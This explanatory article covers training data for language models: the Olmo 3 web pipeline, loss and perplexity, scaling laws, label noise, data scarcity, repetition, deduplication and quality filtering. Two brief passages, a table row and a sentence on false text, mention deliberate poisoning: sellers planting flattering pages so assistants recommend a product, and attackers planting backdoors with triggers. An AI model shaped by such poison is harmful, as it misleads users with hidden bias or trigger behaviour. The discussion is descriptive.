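# Training data in machine learning: quality, poisoning and the economics of scale

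## How training data shapes a model

Training data is the collection of examples from which a machine-learning model learns its behaviour. To train a spam filter, for example, a developer supplies thousands of messages marked "spam" or "not spam", and a fitting procedure finds rules that reproduce the marks, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, also learn from examples, in their case trillions of words of text, much of it from the open web. More text usually makes a model better, though each addition helps less than the one before, and some text makes it worse. Because anyone can publish on the web, outsiders can put text there to change what a model does.

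### Learning by prediction

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The function has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open models with between 0.9 billion and 375 billion parameters.

Training starts from random parameters, so the model's first predictions are useless. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the loop that improves them. The training procedure runs a passage through the model and combines the probabilities the model gave to each actual next token into one error score. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, adjusts all the parameters to make the passage slightly more probable, and repeats the process with the next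 passage.

A model learns facts and grammar from its training text, without anyone entering them directly. If "Paris" usually follows "the capital of France is" in that text, training adjusts the parameters to give "Paris" a high probability there. If the text usually had "Copenhagen" instead, the model would learn that by the same procedure. The K2 Team therefore treat each document as a dataset, in which every token is a label for the context before it. A page of a thousand tokens holds about a thousand labels, and some can be wrong while the rest are right.

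### The stages of training

Developers first run this loop on a huge and varied corpus, a stage called pretraining. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, calls the result a base model and notes that it is generally not yet fit for practical use, because it continues text and may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as example answers to users' requests. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the procedure makes the successful behaviour more likely. Much of the training text in reinforcement learning is the model's own output.

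Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and posttraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition, and uses the term for any intermediate phase whose data is more specialised than the pretraining corpus but less specialised than the final training set. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the token counts for two open model families, and the K2 Team reports them for a third.

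| Model family | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion |
| K2-Horizon (largest model) | 15.1 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 330 billion of fine-tuning, plus reinforcement learning |

The sources of the text change along with the amounts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Web pages supplied 76% of the pretraining tokens, and academic PDFs and program code supplied most of the rest. In the mid-training mix, well over half the tokens are synthetic, meaning that models or programs wrote them. These include mathematics problems, code, question-and-answer pairs and worked reasoning.

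Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. This is roughly right, but pretraining now includes material that was once reserved for later stages. Nearly 17% of the K2-Horizon pretraining corpus, for example, consists of worked solutions with explicit reasoning. Token counts are also a poor guide to how much a data source influences a model. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer and chat data out of pretraining partly because small amounts of it change test scores so much that they mask the effect of every other source.

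### From a web page to the corpus

In the data pipeline that Ettinger and colleagues built for Olmo 3, a hobbyist's page on bleeding bicycle brakes would enter through Common Crawl, a public archive whose software has been copying web pages for years. The developers used 104 of its releases, which run to the end of 2024 and hold 252.6 billion documents.

A program first extracts the text from each web page and discards the code and layout. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a corpus of German academic websites, reports that failed extraction and a minimum length of 300 characters together removed 58% of 1.88 billion captured pages.

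Fixed rules then drop pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that are too short or too long, pages full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases, and pages that a small language detector does not classify as English. This leaves 38.8 billion documents. The brake page is among them, but the crawler has visited it many times and other sites have copied it. Exact deduplication, which compares a digital fingerprint of each text, cuts the pool to 12.8 billion. A second pass removes near-copies that differ in a header or footer, keeping the most recent one, and leaves 9.8 billion. A third pass cuts long strings that recur across documents, such as menus and legal notices.

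Two classifiers then sort the remaining pages. One assigns each page to one of 24 topics, and the other scores its quality. The developers rank the pages within each topic by that score, and a page's rank determines how often it appears in training. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% of a topic is left out and the top 5% appears seven times. The final training mix draws on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those the developers started with.

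No person has read the brake page at any point in this process. Reading the deduplicated pool alone would take one person about 300 years at one document a second, without breaks. People write the rules, pick the examples from which the classifiers learn, and look at samples. The K2 Team built a tool that displays random documents, and they rank this direct inspection among their most valuable practices. For the PDFs in Olmo 3, human annotators helped decide which types of document should count as private, and models then applied the resulting rules to the collection. A developer can therefore know the corpus well in general without knowing what a particular page contains.

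### Loss and perplexity

The loss is the error score that drives training. Developers also compute it on text held back from training to see how well a model predicts new text. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token, and the model gave probability 1/8 to "really" after "I", 1/2 to "like" after "I really", and 1/4 to "chocolate" after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, 1.39, is the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.39 = 4, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If more training raises the probability of "chocolate" to 1/2, the loss falls to 1.16 and the perplexity to 3.2.

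With logarithms to base 2, the same average is 2 bits per token, the space a compression program would need if it used the model's predictions. This is why *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as building a compressor for a very large body of data.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), a model that guesses at random has a loss of about 10.8, or a perplexity of roughly 50,000, the size of its vocabulary. The best model trained on a small raw sample of the web reached a loss of 3.37, or a perplexity of 29.

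Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds later. Loss also does not track every skill. During mid-training of the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, scores on a broad knowledge test dropped by about 28 points at one checkpoint and recovered by the next, with no matching jump in the loss.

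OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The figures give loss by date, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from more or better data.

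### The basic scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss before anyone pays for the full training run. The standard form comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the error due to the model being too small to capture all the regularities in the text, and the second is the error due to the limited amount of training text. E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because many continuations are possible after a phrase like "I really like", and no amount of training can determine which one a given writer chose.

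Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to more than 400 models and obtained A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7, b = 0.28 and E = 1.69. For a model of 10 billion parameters, the size term is 0.16. With 100 billion tokens, the data term is 0.34 and the loss is 2.19. Doubling the data to 200 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.060. Doubling it again lowers the loss by only 0.050, although this takes twice as much new text. Even with unlimited data, this model's loss would not fall below 1.85, because more data does not reduce the size term or E.

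These constants are historical and serve here as an illustration; the form of the law has held up better than they have. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the original data and found that the published values fit it badly. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted the same formula to results from another web corpus and got exponents of 0.35 for both terms and an E of about 1.87. For the same computing budget, the optimal model has 70 billion parameters under their fit and 40 billion under the original. The formula also extrapolates poorly. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), a version fitted to small runs became less accurate as it was applied to larger ones, up to 50 times the computing power.

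D also gives every token equal weight, whether it comes from a textbook or from gibberish. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) adds a single number for quality to the formula, but text can be bad in ways that have little in common.

### Ways in which data can be bad

| Kind | Example | What it does to the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Documents of invented letter strings such as "htb hqovl bwdws" | There is nothing to predict beyond the strings themselves |
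| Duplicates | One article copied to forty sites | The lesson is sound, but repetition soon adds little |
| Irrelevance | Board-game rules, for a model that will read X-ray reports | The lesson is sound and takes up capacity and computing time |
| Toxicity | A forum thread of racial abuse | The model learns correctly how such threads go on, and may produce one |
| Falsehood | "The capital of France is Copenhagen" | A wrong label stands in a context where the right one belongs |
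| Text written by models | Programming exercises, 73% of which end with "Good luck!" | Often correct, but narrow and full of tics |
| Deliberate poison | Flattering pages that a seller plants so that assistants recommend a product | Someone has picked both the context and the label |

The "Good luck!" exercises are real; the K2 Team found the habit in their own synthetic data and stripped it out.

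Noise may be among the least harmful flaws in training data, although it looks like the most harmful. Mohri and colleagues added random strings to a sample of web text and, in other runs, added more web pages with their words scrambled. These additions made a model of 15 million parameters worse, but the gap closed with larger models and long enough training. At 330 million parameters, most of the scrambled sets gave a lower loss than the clean sample alone. Their explanation is that a large enough model can use context to distinguish junk from normal text and keep what it learns from each separate, while scrambled pages still show which words occur together.

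A false sentence can look exactly like a true one, and Mohri and colleagues expect a model trained on enough false text to learn the wrong answer. They argue that the web contains too little falsehood to matter much. For astronomy exam questions, a model acting as judge found on average 2.03 matching web documents that supported the right answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. This is weak evidence, because the check covered only four subjects and only documents that shared keywords with the questions. It also doesn't apply to deliberate poisoning, because an attacker can choose a subject the web barely covers, or plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

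The harm an error does also depends on how far it spreads through a document. The K2 Team treat "2+2=5" in a long worked solution as one mislabelled token among thousands of good ones. For this reason, they did not check most of their roughly 10 trillion synthetic pretraining tokens for correctness, and removed only faults that spoil many tokens at once, such as endless loops and texts that break off.

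### Quality depends on the use

Most of the table's entries would be classified differently if the model had a different purpose. The thread of racial abuse is a liability in the training data for a customer-service assistant, but a program that has to detect abuse needs it. If the hobbyist had written about brakes in German, the page would have been useless to the makers of Olmo 3, whereas RefinedGAW exists to collect German pages. Developers discard a great deal of text because of its language alone. In the sample that Mohri and colleagues used, an English filter left 28% of the tokens.

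Older research on data quality dealt with structured records collected for a known task. Subramanyam and colleagues list the usual criteria as accuracy, completeness, consistency, timeliness, uniqueness and validity. Web text isn't collected for a particular task, so the people building a quality filter have to choose one. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier with collections of instructions, chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from an internet forum as examples of good text, and a sample of ordinary web text as examples of bad text. A high score therefore means that a page resembles the sort of text an assistant should produce, and a fine poem or a court record could score low even if nothing is wrong with it.

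The same team searched for the best proportions of topics by training many small models on different mixtures. The best mixture was different for tests of general questions, mathematics and coding. Even with the same tests, the best mixture can change with the size of the model. Mathematics and instruction-style data help small models quickly and then stop helping, while ordinary web text keeps helping as models grow. The K2 Team compared three mixtures and predicted that the one that did best in models with 1.5 billion parameters would do worst at 32 billion.

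## Estimating what more data will add

A developer deciding whether to gather more text can start from the data term of the basic scaling law, B/D^b. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the size term and E total 1.873 for a model of 7 billion parameters, and the data term is added to that.

| Training tokens | Data term | Loss | Perplexity | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
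| 140 billion | 0.311 | 2.184 | 8.9 | |
| 280 billion | 0.256 | 2.129 | 8.4 | 0.055 |
| 560 billion | 0.211 | 2.084 | 8.0 | 0.045 |
| 1.12 trillion | 0.174 | 2.046 | 7.7 | 0.037 |

Doubling the training text cuts the data term by about 18%, since 2^-0.28 is about 0.82. Halving the term takes about 12 times as much text.

More text also requires more computing. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so doubling the text adds as much computing as doubling the model. At 140 billion tokens, doubling the text lowers the loss by 0.055, while doubling the model to 14 billion parameters instead would lower it by 0.038. At 560 billion tokens the two gains are almost equal, and beyond that a larger model helps more, though it also takes more computing to run after training.

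### Fitting the curve from small runs

Those constants come from another laboratory's models, so a developer with money at stake should fit new ones. The crudest method is to train one model size three times, doubling the amount of text each time, and measure the two drops in loss. Dividing the second drop by the first gives a ratio r, and each later drop should be r times the one before. The total gain from all further doublings is then the second drop times r/(1−r). With drops of 0.055 and 0.045, r is 0.82 and the remaining gain is about 0.2. But if a measurement error of 0.005 changes the first drop to 0.050, r becomes 0.9 and the estimate doubles to 0.4.

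Researchers therefore use many more runs. For *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) did 60 single-pass training runs, using models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters and 50 million to 6 billion tokens. They kept the other settings fixed and tested every model on the same held-out documents. They then used a search program to find the five constants that gave the smallest total error, with outliers given less weight. They started the search from 324 guesses because a single search can settle on a poor answer. The fitted curve accounted for 99.8% of the variation in loss.

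Each run has to go to its own planned end. Training procedures usually make smaller adjustments towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss, so a long run stopped halfway looks worse than a complete run of half the length. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, warn that comparing such intermediate checkpoints can rank the options in the wrong order.

A good fit to small runs doesn't guarantee a good forecast for large ones. The constants of Lovelace and colleagues, when extended to the 7-billion-parameter model, give a gain of 0.022 for doubling the data from 140 to 280 billion tokens, less than half the 0.055 in the table. The two groups used different text and split it into tokens differently, and the example is far outside the range of the newer fit.

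Constants can fail to transfer even when two groups use the same corpus. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues trained on C4, a filtered web corpus, and took the constants for their base curve from Hoffmann and colleagues' results on C4. Lovelace and colleagues found that these borrowed constants accounted for 71% of the variation in the single-pass runs, compared with 99% for constants fitted to those runs. Refitting the constants also reversed the recommendation for developers short of text, from training a smaller model for more epochs (full passes through the data) to training a larger model for fewer.

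Cleaning the text also changes the curve. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* draws on more than 2,000 models trained on 23 versions of a corpus that differed in deduplication, filtering and rewriting. These treatments changed both the exponents and the multipliers. Curves with different exponents can cross, and the ranking of the datasets did depend on scale. The version that performs best in a small pilot may therefore not be the best in the full run. The most useful check on a fitted curve is to predict the loss of a run larger than any in the fit, then train it and compare.

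### Examples with wrong labels

So far every example has counted equally. For labelled data with random errors, a short calculation gives the effective sample size, the number of clean examples that would teach a model as much as the noisy data.

Suppose people mark messages as spam (+1) or not spam (−1), and with probability e they slip and enter the opposite mark. A true spam message then contributes +1 with probability 1−e and −1 with probability e, which averages 1−2e. For other messages the average is −(1−2e). The slips have weakened the signal by a factor of 1−2e, while the random scatter of the labels stays about as large as before. The scatter of an average falls with the square root of the number of examples, so making up for the weaker signal takes 1/(1−2e)^2 times as many. In other words:

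effective sample size = D(1−2e)^2

If 20% of the labels are wrong, the factor is 0.6 squared, or 0.36, so a million labels are as useful as 360,000 clean ones. The equivalent is 640,000 at a 10% error rate and 40,000 at 40%. At 50%, the labels are random and provide no information.

Subramanyam and colleagues derive the same formula from a corrected error score. They take 1−e times the score against the recorded label, subtract e times the score against the opposite label, and divide the result by 1−2e. On average, the corrected score equals the score against the true label, but the division multiplies its variance by 1/(1−2e)^2, and only more examples can reduce that variance.

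The formula can help a firm decide whether to check its existing labels or buy more. If it has a million labels and 20% are wrong, cutting the error rate to 10% helps as much as buying about 780,000 more labels of the old quality. This holds only when there are two classes and the errors are unrelated to the content. If the annotators always mark newsletters as spam, the errors don't average out, and more labels from the same people only strengthen the model's tendency to classify newsletters as spam.

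### Quality in the scaling law

For running text, Subramanyam and colleagues put quality into the scaling law as a number Q between 0 and 1:

loss = A/N^a + B/(D^b × Q^g) + E

With Q = 1 this is the ordinary law. The exponent g measures how much the loss suffers as quality falls.

They offer two ways to estimate Q. The simpler is 1 minus the share of corrupted data, which a developer can estimate by inspecting a random sample. If 10% is corrupt, Q is 0.9. The other is e^(−Δ), where Δ is a "deficiency" score that is zero for ideal data and can add up several faults, such as noise, narrow coverage, repetition and machine-written text. This version is more flexible but less objective, because somebody has to choose how much weight each fault gets.

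To test the law, they trained a translation model of about 133 million parameters on up to 2 million sentence pairs, and a small eight-layer language model on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens. They damaged between 0% and 50% of the samples, either by blanking half the tokens in a sentence pair or by replacing half the tokens in a web text with random ones. Each task took 63 runs, covering three amounts of data and seven quality levels, with three repeats of each combination. The fitted exponent g on quality Q was about 0.17 for translation, so lowering Q from 1 to 0.5 raises the data term by 13%. For language modelling, g was about 0.40, and the same drop in Q raises the data term by 32%.

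Subramanyam and colleagues conclude from both exponents being below 1 that effective data shrinks more slowly than quality, but this doesn't follow for the language model. In the law as written, D^b × Q^g equals (D × Q^(g/b))^b, so the exponent that turns quality into effective data is g/b, which is 0.69 for translation and 1.01 for language modelling. Training the language model on a dataset with half its documents damaged worked about as well as training it on the clean half alone would have. The damaged documents added roughly nothing but did no harm beyond the space they took up, which fits what Mohri and colleagues found when they added junk to web text.

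The evidence for the law is thin. Each task used a single model size, so the experiments could not show whether Q matters more or less as models grow. The experimenters damaged the data at random and knew exactly how much damage they had done, which nobody knows for a web crawl. The law is a reasonable way to think about the trade-off between cleaning data and collecting more, but a developer should not apply its exponents to another corpus.

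### How much human text is left

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl at more than 300 billion pages and probably over 100 trillion tokens, and it grows by 3 to 5 billion pages a month. Much of this is copies and junk, and the makers of Olmo 3 kept only about one web document in eighty. Training sets have also grown quickly. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained its first Llama model on about 1 trillion tokens and the Llama 4 family on up to 40 trillion.

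*AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, repeats an unsourced estimate that language models will use up public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, and high-quality text perhaps as early as 2026. Such dates depend on how fast training sets grow and what counts as high quality. In 2023, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* cited a forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) write that the best public text is already exhausted. The K2 Team's use of roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens is consistent with that view.

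Text outside the open web adds less than one might expect. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's library, containing 242 billion tokens in total, equal to 4% of the Olmo 3 pretraining set. Some sources are also producing less new human writing. 爱范儿 reports that new questions on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell from more than 200,000 a month to under 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

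The shortage is far worse outside English. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. Muennighoff and colleagues put the filtered web text in one multilingual collection at around 100 million tokens each for Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian, less than a thousandth of what the 7-billion-parameter example starts with.

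### Repeating text in pretraining

A developer who runs short of good text can add worse text or train on the good text again. In the classic study of repetition, Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. They trained one model of 8.7 billion parameters on the same 44 billion tokens four times. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

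They describe the decline with a formula for effective data:

effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of extra passes, and R* a fitted constant of about 15. Four epochs (R = 3) then count as 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and 16 epochs as 10.5. However many epochs the training runs for, the text never counts as more than about 16U fresh tokens.

This led to the rule that about four epochs are nearly as good as fresh data and that returns fade quickly after 16. However, the formula is flawed because it allows extra passes to become useless but never harmful. In practice, the loss can rise again as a model memorises its training text and predicts new text less well. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their runs but left it out of the formula.

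Lovelace and colleagues count repeated tokens as if they were fresh, then add a penalty for memorisation. In its simplest form the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of extra passes and N/U is the number of parameters per unique token. A more flexible version has four fitted constants. For a 250-million-parameter model trained for eight passes over 200 million tokens, that version gives a penalty of about 0.135. Fresh tokens in place of the repeats would lower the loss by about 0.83, so repetition still lowers it by about 0.7.

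On runs with more than one epoch, the simplest penalty accounted for 95% of the variation in loss and the older formula for 58%. Lovelace and colleagues also let each law choose a model size and a number of epochs for the same computing budget, and then trained the models. With 500 million unique tokens and the largest budget they tried at that amount of text, the choices differed widely:

| Law | Recommended model | Epochs | Perplexity |
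|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues (repeats count as fresh) | 700 million parameters | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues (effective data) | 950 million parameters | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues (penalty) | 2.2 billion parameters | 3 | 17.7 |

This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the recommended models were not among those used to fit the law. The range is still small, however. The simplest penalty and the four-constant version both fit the small runs well, but they give very different estimates for the 7-billion-parameter model with 140 billion tokens and 16 epochs. The simplest gives 0.017, implying that heavy repetition does little harm at that size, while the four-constant version gives 0.16, implying severe harm.

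Chai and Xiong price the repeated token directly. They take a model trained for several epochs, find how much fresh text would have brought the same model to the same loss in one pass, and divide the gain in fresh tokens by the number of repeated ones. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. With more epochs the average value fell, and it reached one half at about

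2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs, where D includes the repeats. That is four or five epochs for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300. For the 7-billion-parameter model with 140 billion unique tokens, the formula gives between nine and ten epochs, although the largest model behind it had only 361 million parameters.

Chai and Xiong's results also explain why earlier studies seemed to disagree about model size. When they trained every model on the same billion tokens, a 127-million-parameter model did best after about 15 epochs and a 2-billion-parameter model after about 4. When they gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number of epochs on web pages stayed near 4 at every size. A developer who moves to a larger model on the same text should therefore repeat that text fewer times.

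The effect of repetition depends on the order and kind of text as well as the number of repeats. Showing the model one portion of the text many times in a row, instead of returning to it in each epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a very large amount. After 16 epochs, a small model trained on program code was well past its best point, while one trained on books had not got worse at all. Repetition generally did more harm with more predictable sources, and code is more predictable than prose.

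### Making repetition safer

The limits on repetition depend partly on how strongly the training procedure discourages memorisation. Developers usually do this with weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so that only patterns that keep recurring have a lasting effect. Lovelace and colleagues found that weight decay of ten times the standard strength cut the constant P by about 70%. With 250 million unique tokens and a large computing budget, the best model under strong weight decay reached a perplexity of 20.3, against 23.1 under the standard setting. Strong weight decay made models worse in a single pass over fresh text, so it helps only when the developer has much more computing power than text.

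In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) got a larger effect with only 100 million unique tokens. For a model of 257 million parameters, stronger weight decay, with the number of epochs and the learning rate tuned to match, lowered the loss from 3.88 to 3.42. They also added a second training task, in which the model predicts the next token while random earlier tokens are hidden. This helped at every size they tried, and they estimate it was worth about 1.3 times as much unique text. The task needs an extra pass through the model for every batch, so the developer uses more computing time to make up for having less data.

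Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in the basic law that matters whenever text is scarce. The law adds separate terms for model size and data, which implies that going from 100 million to 400 million unique tokens helps small and large models equally. In their runs the large models gained more, so a forecast from small models will tend to understate how much extra unique text helps a large one.

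### Repetition in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, repeating data can work better than adding new data. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained base models on worked solutions with long written reasoning. They held the number of training steps at 51,200 and varied the number of different solutions. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model averaged 17% on two mathematics competitions and a graduate-level science test after one pass through 51,200 solutions, compared with 38% after 128 passes through 400 solutions.

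Much of the gap seems to come from the model learning to finish its solutions. After one pass over the large set, it finished only 24% of its attempts, and the rest ran on until they hit the length limit, usually without an answer. After 32 passes over a smaller set, it finished 89%. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which also suggests that the model was learning how to set out and finish an argument more than new mathematics. Kopiczko and colleagues leave the full explanation open.

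One suggestion is to stop training when the model predicts nearly every token of its training examples correctly, because scores stopped improving at that point. Training for longer can lower scores. A smaller model with 4 billion parameters peaked at 29% after eight epochs and had fallen to 12% after 128.

New examples could still help. When a strong model had written the solutions, training for four times as many steps, with more solutions as well as repetition, raised the best share of problems solved in at least one attempt from 55% to 67%. When a much weaker model had written them, the same increase in steps lowered that share from 54% to 50%. For a developer with a few thousand good examples, training on them for more epochs is a cheap first step before paying for more. These results come from reasoning tests on models already trained on trillions of tokens, so they don't justify repeating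 pretraining text 128 times.

### Duplicates nobody planned

Planned epochs repeat every text equally, but a web corpus also contains texts that slipped through deduplication and appear far more often than the rest. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) that even a small fraction of repeated text can severely degrade a model if it recurs at certain frequencies. The repetition especially damaged induction heads, parts of a model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the same text.

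Chudnovsky and colleagues measured how much computing power is wasted when training data is repeated. In each run, 90% of the tokens came from documents used once and 10% from a smaller pool used repeatedly. They changed only the size of the pool. A large pool repeated a few times did little harm, and a tiny pool repeated thousands of times usually did little harm either. Pools between these extremes did the most. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst pool had about 4.5 million tokens and was used roughly 155 times. That model ended no better than one trained on clean text with 67% of the computing power.

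A likely reason is that memorising a small pool takes up little of a model's capacity, and a large pool recurs too seldom to be worth memorising, while a middling pool recurs often enough to be memorised and takes up much more capacity than a small one. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same peak in a simple statistical model with limited capacity, so it doesn't depend on the details of language models. The loss rose by only a few percent in these runs, but the scaling curve is so flat that a rise this small can cancel the benefit of a third of the computing budget. That estimate rests on a curve fitted to six runs, so the exact share is uncertain.

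Larger models were hurt more, and Kazdan and colleagues give a reason to expect this to continue. They compared how different documents change a model's parameters during training. In weak models, an English text and its German translation changed the parameters in unrelated directions. In more capable models the two changes were more alike, so the translation acted more like a second copy of the original. The same corpus can therefore contain less distinct material for a stronger model.

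They express this as another effective sample size. If n documents draw on K distinct meanings, and ρ measures how similar the adjustments from two texts with the same meaning are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then

effective documents ≈ n / (1 + ρ × n/K)

If a billion documents contain 100 million distinct meanings (K), a weak model with ρ = 0.1 gets the benefit of 500 million documents, and a stronger one with ρ = 0.5 gets the benefit of 167 million. More documents cannot raise that number above K/ρ unless they add new meanings.

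The problem is hard to detect in small pilot runs. If a page has one near-copy in the corpus, a 1% sample that includes the page has only a 1% chance of including the copy. When Kazdan and colleagues compared 190 million documents from a deduplicated web corpus, close matches became more common at a steady rate as the sample grew, then much faster above 10 million documents. They also trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on limited pools of text. The smallest models followed the usual scaling curve even when the pool was small, so their results gave no sign of the losses seen in the larger models.

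They propose estimating K from how closely documents in a sample of the training text resemble their nearest neighbours, then using it to correct the forecast. On their own runs, the corrected forecast missed the loss by 0.9% on average. Those runs used exact copies as a stand-in for texts with the same meaning, because models that small cannot recognise a translation as a repeat. Exact copies are the worst case, so the penalty for paraphrases and translations in a large model is probably smaller, but they did not measure it.

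## Deciding how much low-quality text to remove

A developer who runs short of good text can repeat it or loosen the filter to include lower-quality text. Which works better depends mainly on computing power. Experiments from 2026 suggest that with enough computing power, not filtering at all works best, though the largest training runs are still far from using that much.

### What each filter leaves

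Developers usually run the filters that need little compute first, so that those that need more have less text to process. Mohri and colleagues ran the filters of DCLM, a public project for comparing ways of building training sets, on a random sample of Common Crawl and measured how much text each one left.

| Filter | What a page needs to pass | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English, alone | A high enough English score from a small language classifier | 28.2% |
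| Repetition, alone | Few enough repeated lines, paragraphs and word sequences | 45.3% |
| Stop words, alone | At least two occurrences of common words such as "the", "of" and "with" | 50.4% |
| All the rules of RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus | All of the above and several similar tests | 13% |
| Full DCLM pipeline | RefinedWeb's rules, then deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

For other languages, the first step removes far more text. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a model trained mainly on German. From one crawl of 2.3 billion documents, the language filter kept 0.83%, and rules about lines, whole documents and web addresses reduced that to 0.16%, or 3.7 million documents.

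The rules are crude. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that one widely used set, at its standard thresholds, removed a substantial amount of good technical writing. This is probably because formulas and program listings contain many symbols and few ordinary words. The model's developers sorted pages by subject first and gave each subject its own rules. For example, a suspicious-looking page of code was removed only if it also had a low quality score, and they did not apply the classifier to mathematics pages.

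### What a quality classifier selects

The classifier makes the deepest cut, from 13% to 2.1% in the DCLM pipeline. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build one. As with Olmo 3, the developer starts with a small reference set of good text and a sample of ordinary web pages. A program turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a simple statistical model learns to tell the two groups apart. The model then scores each page by how likely it is to come from the reference set, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring pages, for example the top 10%.

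In another design, a large language model grades a sample of pages, for instance on how educational they are. A smaller model learns to predict those grades and then grades the whole crawl. *OPEN-1B* (2026) used a public corpus graded in this way and kept pages that scored at least 3, about a quarter of the corpus.

A classifier of the first kind ranks web pages by how common such pages are in the reference set divided by how common they are on the web, though many developers assume it finds pages that resemble the reference set. Suppose plain encyclopedia-style articles make up 4% of the reference set and 2% of the web, while worked exercises make up 1% and 0.1%. The exercises rank higher because their ratio is 10 and the articles' ratio is 2, even though the articles are more typical of the reference set.

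Nait Saada and colleagues tested the effects of filtering on models with 350 million parameters. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on a test of school science questions. But with most reference sets, the loss on the reference set itself fell at first and then rose as the filter tightened. With two of them, a strict filter led to a higher loss than no filter. The strictly filtered models improved only on the part of the reference set that looked least like ordinary web text. That part was also closest to the science test, which explains why the test scores rose.

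In a further experiment, they treated the top 20% of a web corpus as a new reference set, large enough to train on without repetition. A model trained on this set scored 50.1%, while one trained on the top 1% of the corpus, as ranked against the set, scored 53.8%. They conclude that a classifier is useful mainly for removing bad text at scale, and they advise against using it to select a tiny "golden" subset. However, they always kept enough text to avoid repetition, so they did not test how strict a filter should be when good text runs short.

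### Why the best threshold depends on computing power

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) had already reported that aggressive filtering made a language model worse on many tests. Gao suspected that the quality score was a poor proxy for real quality, and that selecting too strictly by it harmed the model. If so, the problem lies in the score and does not depend on the budget.

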